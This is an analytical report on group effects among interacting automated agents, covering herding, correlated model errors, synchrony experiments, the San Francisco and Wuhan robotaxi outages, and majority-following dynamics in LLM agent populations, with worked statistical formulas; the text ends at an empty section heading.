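# Group Behaviour Among Interacting AI Agents Outside Finance

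## What counts as a group effect among automated agents

Automated agents are programs that observe a situation and act on it without a person approving each step. They increasingly share shops, web pages, roads and forums with other agents, and what they do together can differ a good deal from what each would do alone. Suppose a thousand agents each have to book a table at one of twenty similar restaurants. If each agent reads the menus and reviews and decides by itself, the bookings spread out roughly according to what the restaurants offer, and a second run gives nearly the same spread. If each agent can also see how many bookings the others have made so far, a few early bookings, partly a matter of luck, make one restaurant look popular. Later agents reasonably take popularity as a sign of quality and book there too. By the end, one restaurant may hold most of the bookings, and a rerun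 may favour a different one.

The two cases differ only in whether the agents can see a counter. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with songs instead of restaurants in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. In all thirteen models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, visible counts shifted recommendations away from those that agents made alone.

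### The terms

In this report, "agent" covers everything from a program that follows a fixed rule, such as cutting a shop's price whenever a rival's price falls, to a large language model (LLM) with tools. An LLM is an AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that is trained on text and produces text or actions in response to a prompt. Some definitions are much narrower. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 widely used products and included only systems that could pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of their own, make changes in the world and adapt to new tasks. A fixed-rule program would not qualify, but this report includes such programs because a group effect only requires that one program's output reach another program's input.

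A population is a set of agents whose actions can affect what the others observe, even if they exchange no messages. Du (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, gives the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that call the same online service. The service limits how many requests it accepts in a given time, so each assistant's calls leave fewer for the others. A group effect is an outcome of the population that differs from what the same agents would produce if they decided independently, such as one restaurant being packed while an equally good one next door is empty.

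Herding means relying more on others' choices and less on one's own judgment or information, as when a traveller skips the café in her guidebook because the one next door has a queue. In a cascade, each adoption makes further adoptions more likely. In a standing ovation, for example, each person who stands makes it more awkward for the rest to stay seated. Synchrony means acting at the same time or in the same phase, as when timers start thousands of dishwashers at the beginning of the cheap night tariff. In a feedback loop, agents' outputs change the inputs to their later decisions. A familiar example is the howl that builds when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker.

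Herding, cascades and synchrony can occur separately. If an experimenter shows an agent an invented majority and the agent gives in, that is herding, but it cannot lead to a cascade because the agent's actions don't change the majority it sees. Hashemi and colleagues make this criticism of much of the earlier work on conformity in LLMs, in which experimenters supplied the social signal. The dishwashers are synchronous although none of them responds to another.

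### The independent baseline

The basic test for a group effect compares agents that can see one another's choices with an independent baseline, in which they cannot. Everything else, including the model, instructions and options, should stay the same. The baseline also has to be run repeatedly, because independent runs differ a little by chance and a group effect has to exceed that variation.

A collective result can be bad without being a group effect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two copies of GPT-3.5 had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on data based on American practice (yield to the right), the other on Indian practice (yield to the left). The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each model did what it had learned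 to do, but the two actions were incompatible. Because each model produced its action from a description of the scene, the failure already appears in the independent baseline. It is a serious coordination problem, but not a group effect by the definition above.

The baseline can also be lopsided from the start. A thousand copies of one model may all choose the same restaurant without seeing a counter, because they share training data and instructions. In the freight-market study *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), LLM agents play shippers, the firms that need goods moved and choose who will carry them. These agents "share a prior rather than observe one another", which the study calls a cascade that is complete at the start. Here it is called a shared cause, meaning a common model, rule, input or failure that makes agents act alike without influencing one another.

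### Shared cause and human direction

When agents behave alike because they influence one another, an observer can see the same pattern as when they respond separately to a shared cause. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) illustrates it with a person and a mirror image that move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing of optics could watch for years without learning whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or both respond to something else.

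An earlier paper, Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows with a small model how stubborn the problem is. Simplified, it makes a member's expected behaviour y depend on the average behaviour of its group, ȳ, and on a trait of its own, z:

y = b·ȳ + c·z

The number b is the strength of the influence, and c is the direct effect of the trait. If all members of a group have the same z, averaging over the group gives ȳ = b·ȳ + c·z, so ȳ = c·z / (1 − b). Data on behaviour can then show only the ratio c / (1 − b). A ratio of 2 fits groups with no influence (b = 0, c = 2) exactly as well as groups with strong influence (b = 0.5, c = 1), and more data of the same sort will not help. Manski was writing about people, whose traits usually vary within a group. Identical traits, the worst case for separating b from c, are normal when every agent in a group runs one model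 with one set of instructions.

Knowing which agents are connected is not enough to show that one influenced another. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that it is generally impossible to use observational network data to separate the tendency of similar individuals to form ties, influence along those ties, and the direct effect of individuals' own traits. The review *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and who both gain weight because of their injuries. A researcher who sees only the friendship and the weight gain could easily conclude that weight gain spreads between friends. The review adds that a shared environment can also produce false contagion. Both problems have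 close equivalents among agents. For example, developers may link their agents to others built on the same model, or an outage may hit every customer of one provider at once.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiding the booking counter would stop a cascade, but it wouldn't stop a thousand copies of the same model from independently choosing the same restaurant. Preventing that would require varying the models or their instructions.

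Behaviour that seems to arise spontaneously among agents may instead come from people's instructions, or from one operator running many accounts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human direction on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The software activates agents at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

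I would trust these shares only roughly.

Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours back, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, against 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were minding those accounts. However, a 44-hour gap in an otherwise steady four-hour rhythm is enough to push the measure of irregularity to about 1.5 for an account with a dozen posts, so the check is weaker than it looks unless the calculation leaves that gap out. Regular timing does not establish autonomy either, since an owner can dictate what an agent posts on schedule.

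### A stricter criterion

Some researchers want more than a departure from the baseline before they speak of emergence. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome, meaning information available from the parts jointly and from none of them alone. Toss two coins and ask whether they match: either coin alone tells you nothing, and both together tell you everything. The opposite is redundant information, as from two thermometers in one room. One of their practical tests takes a signal V that describes the whole group, such as its total error, and computes

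Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(agent k now; V later)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the sum runs over all agents. A positive Ψ means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. A negative one settles nothing, because agents that duplicate each other inflate the sum and can hide real synergy.

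*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such tests to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the only feedback was whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten agents respond to "too low" by raising their guesses equally, they overshoot together and then swing back, so they need to behave differently from one another. Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle broke the link between an agent and its habits, and another kept each agent's own pattern over time but disrupted how it lined up with the others. Synergy appeared under every set of instructions, but the agents' differences complemented one another in reaching the target only when the agents had distinct personas and were told to think about what the others might do.

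By this criterion, perfect copies acting in step can never be emergent, since they supply only redundant information. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it would exclude many group effects that matter in practice. A thousand agents that crowd into one restaurant because of a counter have produced a group effect that does real harm, whether or not there is synergy. The independent baseline is more useful for testing such outcomes, and the information measures are better suited to testing whether agents function as a team.

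### What the evidence can show

Records of deployed systems, such as edit histories, posted prices and forum archives, capture behaviour at large scale and with real stakes. They can show what happened and how often, but for the reasons given by Manski and by Shalizi and Thomas, they seldom show why, unless an accident such as an outage changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. They can also show that an expected effect is missing. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents on Moltbook adapted very little to those they interacted with, and that the forum reached no stable consensus despite its large numbers of agents and the dense contact between them.

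In a live trial, researchers change one thing in a running system, ideally at random. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2013 randomised experiment in which a single arbitrary positive rating set off herding among people. Live trials give the strongest evidence of cause, at least for the system in question, but they are rare because they need the operator's consent. They are also harder to design than ordinary trials, because agents with the change may affect agents without it, which makes the comparison unreliable. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, count this among the main obstacles to causal work on groups of AI agents. Using separate populations solves the problem, but each population then gives only one observation of the group's outcome, even if it contains a thousand agents, so a convincing trial needs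 many populations.

Simulations make that easy, because a researcher can run the same population repeatedly, with and without the counter, and see exactly what each agent saw. But the result may not carry over outside the simulation. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared LLM agents with people in a repeated cooperation game on a network. The agents could reproduce the overall course of cooperation, but their individual behaviour was less varied than people's and followed different rules. Matching a group's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a simulation reproduces the mechanism behind it.

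That finding counts most heavily against using LLM agents as stand-ins for people. A simulation meant to predict deployed LLM agents has an advantage because it can use the same model, but the deployed version will usually have other instructions, a memory, tools and an owner with something at stake. Simplifying a simulation to make it larger also limits what it can show. Du reached populations of hundreds by asking each model once to write a strategy as code and then running the code, so the results show what models plan in advance, not how they would react round by round.

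### How AI populations differ from crowds

Physicists and sociologists have studied human crowds for decades. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews many models in which simple local interactions produce consensus, fragmentation or polarisation. Much of this work also applies to software, with some important differences.

Many agents run on few models, because copying a trained model is cheap and few organisations can afford to train a leading one. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake at the same time, unlike people in a crowd, whose different upbringings lead them to make different mistakes. LLM agents have also learned a great deal about social behaviour from their training text before they interact with another agent. Ferrarotti and colleagues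 contrast them with earlier learning agents, which began with no knowledge and acquired all their behaviour in the environment under study.

Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than human ones. A feedback loop that would take a crowd of people days to complete may finish before anyone is watching.

The third difference helps researchers: they can put an agent in the same situation hundreds of times, which is impossible with a person outside small experiments. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) queried a small open model, mistral:7b, 200 times for each situation to estimate how likely it was to share a post. An agent without memory responds to a given prompt in the same way whether it is alone or in a population, so researchers can use these measurements to forecast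 the whole group's behaviour, but only if the prompt they test contains everything the agent will respond to in the population.

This report excludes trading in financial markets, which has a large literature of its own. Several of the best-documented remaining cases involve agents very unlike modern LLMs, such as the bots that followed simple rules and undid each other's edits on Wikipedia. Others involve only two or three agents. How two pricing programs affect each other is weak evidence of how two thousand would, because group size can change the result. In Riedl's guessing game, with groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

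## Agents that act alike and overload what they share

A shared cause, such as a common model or weather forecast, matters most where many agents use something with a fixed capacity, such as a power line, a road junction or a help desk.

Agents that share a model can cause an overload when they reason alike about common information, but sharing a model is not dangerous in itself. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) draws this distinction for LLM agents. Suppose that each of a thousand agents controls a car charger and switches it on at six every evening with a probability of one half. If each agent draws its own random number, close to 500 chargers will come on every evening, although all the agents follow the same policy. But if every agent concludes from two quiet evenings that the third will be quiet too, all thousand chargers will come on at once.

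### How a small correlation becomes a large surge

Let A be the number of agents, out of N, that request a resource in some period, and let p be the probability that any one of them does. Count each agent as 1 if it requests and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of one such count is p(1−p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a covariance for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of agents. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, each covariance equals ρp(1−p), so

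Var(A) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the expected total is 500. At ρ = 0, the variance is 250 and the standard deviation is about 16. At ρ = 0.01, the term in square brackets is 10.99 and the standard deviation rises to about 52. Suppose the local power line can supply 550 chargers. If the totals follow a bell curve, independent agents will exceed this limit on fewer than one evening in a thousand, while agents with a correlation of 0.01 will exceed it on about one evening in six.

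A correlation of 0.01 is so small that anyone who compared two of these agents over a whole year would conclude that they were unrelated. A forecast can produce that correlation by changing every agent's chance of charging only slightly, from 45% on half of all evenings to 55% on the other half.

The problem also does not average out in a larger population. For 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation is 50, or 0.5% of the population. With a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between agents, it is about 500, or 5%, and it stays near 5% however many agents join. One way to reduce ρ is to have each agent wait a random time before acting.

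The formula holds whatever the source of the correlation, but it describes only the spread around the average. Agents that ask too often will overload a resource even at ρ = 0, and that possibility complicates some experiments on LLM agents.

### How alike different models are

Agents from competing companies may still act alike, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on a leaderboard run by HuggingFace and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the team took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the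 three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for those factors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although they have no publicly stated connection.

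Kim and colleagues also simulated how this affects a shared pool of job applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen LLM to rank the same CVs and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75 to the power 20) if the firms had ranked at random. The firms crowd towards the same applicants without seeing each other's lists, which is the same mechanism that causes overload elsewhere, although nothing is overloaded here.

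The comparison with random picks probably overstates the effect. If a question has only one plausible wrong answer, models that get it wrong will choose that answer even if they have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how much agreement counts as excessive depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one includes. Conclusions can change drastically with those choices. The agreement is still real, but this makes it harder to blame on the models. A resource that a thousand agents request at once is overloaded whether they share a quirk or have all responded sensibly to the same facts.

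The figures for forecasting are higher, but the same difficulty arises. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from how error is measured. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so when something happens that nobody could have foreseen, every forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

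*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compares copies of one model with different models. When agents ran alone, their errors correlated at 0.68 within a model and 0.40 across four model families. N forecasters whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to about N / [1 + (N−1)ρ] independent ones, where the term in square brackets comes from the variance formula. Ten copies of a model are therefore equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents from different families to about 2.2. In a simulated prediction market, ten honest copies of one model reached 67.6% accuracy, give or take 5 points, against 70.2% for a single agent working alone, so the experiment detected no benefit from the other nine.

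Most of these tests have right answers, but agents choosing a restaurant or a time to charge a car often have several acceptable options. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) examined choices on a task with no correct answer and found that agreement between models also rose with their capability. This task is closer to the problem of shared capacity, because the mistakes two models make on an exam don't show whether they will choose the same option when several are acceptable.

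None of these correlations can be used directly in the variance formula, because nobody measured them on requests for a limited resource. They do show that the number of suppliers is a poor measure of a population's diversity, which is also the conclusion of *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). Values of 0.4 or more are also far above the 0.01 in the charging example, so even if hard questions and tempting wrong answers account for a large part of the correlation, the rest would still be large enough to be a concern.

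### The El Farol game

The economist Brian Arthur described the standard puzzle about shared capacity in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe. Everyone wants to go to the bar if it is quiet and stay home if it is crowded, and they must all decide at the same time. Any attendance forecast that everyone believes will be wrong. For example, if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

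Mori and Johnson had LLM agents play this game in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. Each run had only three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. An agent scored +1 for going when attendance stayed within capacity, +1 for staying away when attendance exceeded it, and −1 otherwise. Each agent was given the number of players, the capacity and, typically, the attendance of the last five to ten rounds. It could not talk to the others and was not told that they were LLMs. Most agents also received a one-line personality, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian.

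With four agents and room for two, the larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. If four agents each tossed a fair coin to decide whether to go, they would overload it in 31.25% of rounds, the chance of three or four heads. Mori and Johnson chose this benchmark because it makes expected demand equal to capacity. By the same principle, three agents with one place would each go with a probability of one in three, which gives an overload rate of 25.9%.

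The 25.9% figure comes from another set of runs, in which three agents using the larger models all had the same personality. Cautious agents overloaded the bar in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Changing one sentence in the prompt evidently mattered more than the difference between large and small models in the four-agent runs.

Mori and Johnson warn against drawing strong conclusions from the gap between large and small models. Their runs varied the number of agents, capacity, model size, personalities and method of adding randomness all at once, so any of these may have contributed to the gap. They also give no confidence intervals for the two overload rates.

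The coin-toss benchmark also calls for caution because it measures how well agents avoid overload, while the prompt told each agent to maximise its own score. Under these scoring rules, with four players and two places, going and staying pay equally well when each player goes about 65% of the time, and the bar is then overloaded in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better, at 53.8%, which is roughly what one would expect of competent, selfish players. Only the larger models did clearly worse.

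It is also unclear how much correlation contributed to the overloading. Four independent agents that each go 74% of the time will overload the bar in about 72% of rounds. In the runs with identical personalities, the agents' choices fluctuated almost independently of one another, by Mori and Johnson's own measure. The optimists mostly went too often, since three independent agents that each go 80% of the time would overload the bar in about 90% of rounds.

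Two figures in the study are hard to reconcile. With four agents and two places, a round is overloaded only if at least three agents go. If 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson assign 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models to a behavioural group of 42 agents who did so in only 20.6% of rounds on average. If the 72.5% figure comes from those runs, the two figures can't both be right, because 19 agents averaging 54% would push the group's average above 20.6% even if the other 23 had never contributed to an overload.

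The most plausible explanation of the overloads is that the models and their prompts gave the agents a common leaning towards going. Interaction may have added to this through a feedback loop, because each round's attendance entered the history that all the agents read next. Testing for that would have required a baseline in which the same agents chose independently, instead of one based on random coin flips. The results are also weak evidence about large populations. The closest thing to a larger test is an earlier experiment by Takata and colleagues, in which 20 LLM agents that could talk to each other kept attendance fluctuating slightly above the threshold. This was a much milder failure, in a rather different setting.

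### Synchrony through coupling

Agents can also fall into step because they respond to each other, as fireflies do when they flash in unison. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, studied this with 17 LLM agents on a circle, a set-up that physicists have long used for things that repeat, such as body clocks and the alternating current in power grids. An agent's position on the circle is its phase, and agents at the same position are in step. Phase advances according to

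xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ωᵢ + K·fᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the phase of agent i at step t, and ωᵢ is its natural drift, which differs between agents. The agent reads a description of where the others are relative to itself and chooses fᵢ, which is +1 to advance, 0 to stay or −1 to move back. The coupling K sets how far that choice moves it. Nobody tells the agents to synchronise, and they have no memory of earlier steps.

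Left alone, the agents spread out because their drifts ranged from −0.05 to +0.05 radians per step. Over a 100-step run, the fastest gained 10 radians on the slowest, more than one and a half laps. To keep pace with the average at K = 0.08, the fastest agent would have to move back in about five of every eight steps.

The order parameter measures how well the group is aligned:

r₁ = |(1/N) Σ exp(iθⱼ)|

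In this formula, i is the imaginary unit and θⱼ is the position of agent j on the circle. If an arrow of length 1 is drawn from the centre of the circle to each agent, r₁ is the length of the average arrow. It is 1 when all the agents are at the same position, and close to 0 when they are evenly spread, because the arrows cancel. Two equal groups on opposite sides also cancel, so a low r₁ does not always mean disorder. Ezaki and colleagues counted a population as aligned if r₁ was at least 0.9 at the end.

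The researchers then changed only the description that the agents read. One version summarised the broad pattern of the other agents' positions in six numbers. Two more versions were histograms of the share of agents in each of 24 segments of the circle, and these differed from each other only in how they labelled the segments and printed the numbers.

With gpt-5.4-mini, the numerical summary aligned the population in all six runs at each value of K, 0.08 and 0.15, while neither histogram did so in any run. The result was reversed with claude-haiku-4-5 at K = 0.15, where both histograms aligned the population in all six runs and the summary did so in none. With the same model at K = 0.08, the summary aligned none of the six populations, one histogram aligned two, and the other aligned five.

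Interaction is clearly the cause here. Ezaki and colleagues also ran the experiment at K = 0, where the agents still chose but their choices had no effect, which serves as an independent baseline. The trajectories were then identical under every description. Sharing a model was not enough to bring the agents together, and whether their influence on each other did so depended on a formatting decision that a programmer might make in a minute.

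To see where the difference arose, the team took 48 fixed states from the GPT runs and showed each one to the models in all three versions. GPT's probabilities of advancing, staying or moving back shifted by 0.34 on average between versions, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Repeated measurements with the same version differed by only 0.09. The probabilities differed by 0.29 even between the two histogram versions, which carried the same information. Claude and gemini-3.5-flash also responded differently to the same state when the version changed.

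It is not yet clear why the reversal occurred. An agent that moves towards a group ahead of it and back towards a group behind it should help the population to align, and Claude broadly did this with the numerical summary too. However, its response was shifted by about 38 degrees, so its movement did not change direction at the group's position. Ezaki and colleagues suggest this shift as a possible explanation but have not yet tested it in a running population.

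The summary and the histograms also differ in how much detail they retain, so the experiment does not show that wording alone can make a disordered population synchronise. These agents had nothing to gain or lose by aligning. Agents with a goal might be less sensitive to a table's layout, though nobody has yet shown that.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Two well-documented field cases involve robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights stopped working. Cars from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in traffic lanes and at junctions. California's Public Utilities Commission asked the company to explain, and Waymo (2026) answered in a filing of 30 January.

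Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car also waits for a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The answer normally comes quickly, so the check delays the car by only a few moments. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At around 3 pm Waymo began to recall some cars because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and tried to get the cars parked or back to their depots.

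Such a queue can build up quickly even when demand is only modestly above capacity. If the assistants can answer 30 requests a minute and 36 arrive (these figures are invented), the backlog grows by six a minute, and after an hour 360 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 12 minutes, although each request takes no more work than before.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, at most 63, staff or others had to retrieve the car, and some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved.

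Waymo notes that the 1,593 stops include some caused by erratic drivers, heavy traffic and ordinary road conditions such as a congested merge, so the figure does not count only cars stuck at dark signals. It adds that it is not always certain that a car needed the help it received. Waymo also has an interest in the regulator's verdict. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo did not give their duration or the number of requests in the queue.

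Still, the sequence of events makes it fairly clear that the blackout was a shared trigger, that the cars' common rule turned it into a burst of similar requests, and that interaction made the delays worse, because each request lengthened the wait for the others. A single Waymo car in the same blackout would probably have received its answer and driven on. The filing doesn't show how much of the disruption came from the queue and how much from the chaotic traffic.

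Waymo's fixes fit this interpretation. The company added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also now mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The outage in Wuhan looked similar to people on the street. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, runs its largest fully driverless operation there. Its cars began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways at 20:57 on 31 March, according to the police report cited by TechNode (2026). Reuters (2026) reported a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars had stopped. Police said nobody was hurt.

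The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said that investigators were looking for the root cause and that the authorities would publish the results. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the company had still not disclosed the cause five months later, although its cars had been back on some suburban roads since August.

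Unofficial accounts are more specific. An unsourced commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the outage to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, after which each carried out its "minimal risk" manoeuvre by stopping where it was. The same site's report on the service's return, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), also mentions a cloud system failure. One passenger told a newspaper that customer service had blamed the network.

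If that is right, a single failure stopped the cars in Wuhan, and interaction between them played no part. A lone Apollo Go car that lost its connection would have stopped in the same way. The variance formula covers this case at ρ = 1. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking down on a given night, independent faults would strand about one car a night, which a tow truck could deal with. With one common fault, nothing would happen for almost three years on average, and then all 1,000 cars would stop together. Both fleets average the same number of breakdowns, so a safety record that counts incidents per car would not distinguish them until the night all the cars stopped.

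This judgement is provisional because the root cause is unknown. Cloud systems sometimes fail because too many clients call them at once, and if that happened in Wuhan, the cars' requests may have helped bring the platform down. There are at least signs of overload after the cars stopped. One passenger reportedly pressed the emergency button several times, but the system hung up, and the passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

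## How following the majority can lock in a group's choice

The robotaxis in San Francisco affected each other by lengthening a queue, but agents can also influence each other just by seeing what the others have chosen. If each agent follows the majority, a group can settle on an option that most of its members would reject if they saw the others evenly split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) worked out when this can happen in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*.

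### The experiment

In the main runs, 50 copies of one model each held one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents and their current opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. The prompt contained no arguments and no instruction to agree. The agent had no memory and did not see its own previous opinion. The researchers also renamed the agents and reshuffled the list at every step, so no agent could build up a following.

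The researchers used 100 pairs of opinions, mostly political but also including pizza and pasta, and tested nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5 mini. They turned reasoning off or down to a minimum, and stronger models have come out since.

The number m describes a group's state as the share of agents on side A minus the share on side B. It is 1 when everyone supports A, −1 when everyone supports B, and 0 when the group is evenly split. With Gemma 3 27B and the pair "gender self-identification" (A) and "biological sex classification" (B), groups that started evenly split always moved to A. When 45 of the 50 agents started on B, nearly every group ended on B. When 35 started on B, some groups moved to A and others to B. Other combinations of model and opinion pair had only one outcome. Gemma groups always chose renewable energy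 over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split, and Llama 3.1 8B groups always moved towards gender self-identification.

### Majority force and bias

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured P(m), the probability that an agent chooses A when the group is at m. For almost all models and pairs, the measurements fitted one formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0, so P always lies between 0 and 1. The majority force β sets how strongly the agent's choice depends on the majority. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose A or B, and at a high β even a narrow majority determines its choice. The bias h is the agent's own leaning, positive if it favours A. An agent is undecided when m = −h, so h measures how large a majority for B would cancel its preference for A. At h = 0.2, that majority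 is 30 agents out of 50.

Mean-field theory predicts a group's behaviour by replacing individual interactions with their average. This is often a crude approximation, but here it is nearly exact, because every agent really does see the whole group. Count A as +1 and B as −1. An agent answers +1 with probability P and −1 with probability 1 − P, so its expected answer is 2P − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. That answer replaces an old opinion whose expected value is m, because the researchers picked the agent at random. The group therefore drifts towards A when tanh[β(m + h)] is greater than m and towards B when it is smaller. It comes to rest where

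m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This equation also appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where β corresponds to inverse temperature and h to an external magnetic field.

### When a group can stay on the side it disfavours

When β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time. The equation still has three solutions, m = 0.98, m = −0.43 and m = −0.87. At m = 0.98, nearly all agents support A. At m = −0.87, about 47 of 50 agents support B, and new answers tend to preserve that majority. The middle solution is a tipping point, so once 36 of the 50 agents support B, the group drifts further towards B instead of returning to A.

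With a larger bias, the two negative solutions move towards each other, meet and disappear, leaving only the favoured state. At the point where they meet, the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so its slope there is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and since the tanh equals m at a solution, this gives β(1 − m²) = 1, or m = −√(1 − 1/β). Rearranging the equation for m gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Inserting the value of m gives the largest bias at which a group can stay on the wrong side:

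h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

At β = 2, the limit is 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27, so a bias of 0.2 is too small to rule out the disfavoured state. At β = 4, the limit is 0.54. At β = 1 or below, a biased group has no disfavoured state to get stuck in.

In a real group, the disfavoured state eventually ends, because a chance run of answers for A can carry the group back over the tipping point. This takes far longer in larger groups. If agents followed the formula exactly with β = 2 and h = 0.2, a group of 50 would stay on B for roughly a hundred updates per agent, and a group of 500 for billions.

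### How many opinions are vulnerable

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues report that a majority of combinations fell within the limit across all nine models, but they give separate shares only for these three. Within each of the three families tested at two sizes, the larger model usually had the higher majority force, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

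The researchers tested the limit by taking 20 random pairs for each model and starting ten groups per pair with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. Groups stayed on that side when the pair lay within the limit and moved to the favoured side when it lay outside. This is good evidence for the theory, at least in the setting they built it for.

A pair within the limit can trap a group only if something first pushes the group past the tipping point. The share of pairs within the limit also depends on the prompt. In the three models that the researchers tried, four other wordings kept the S-shaped curve but changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the limit. A figure such as "60% of opinions" is therefore specific to one prompt and one list of topics, as well as to one model.

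### What a committed minority can do

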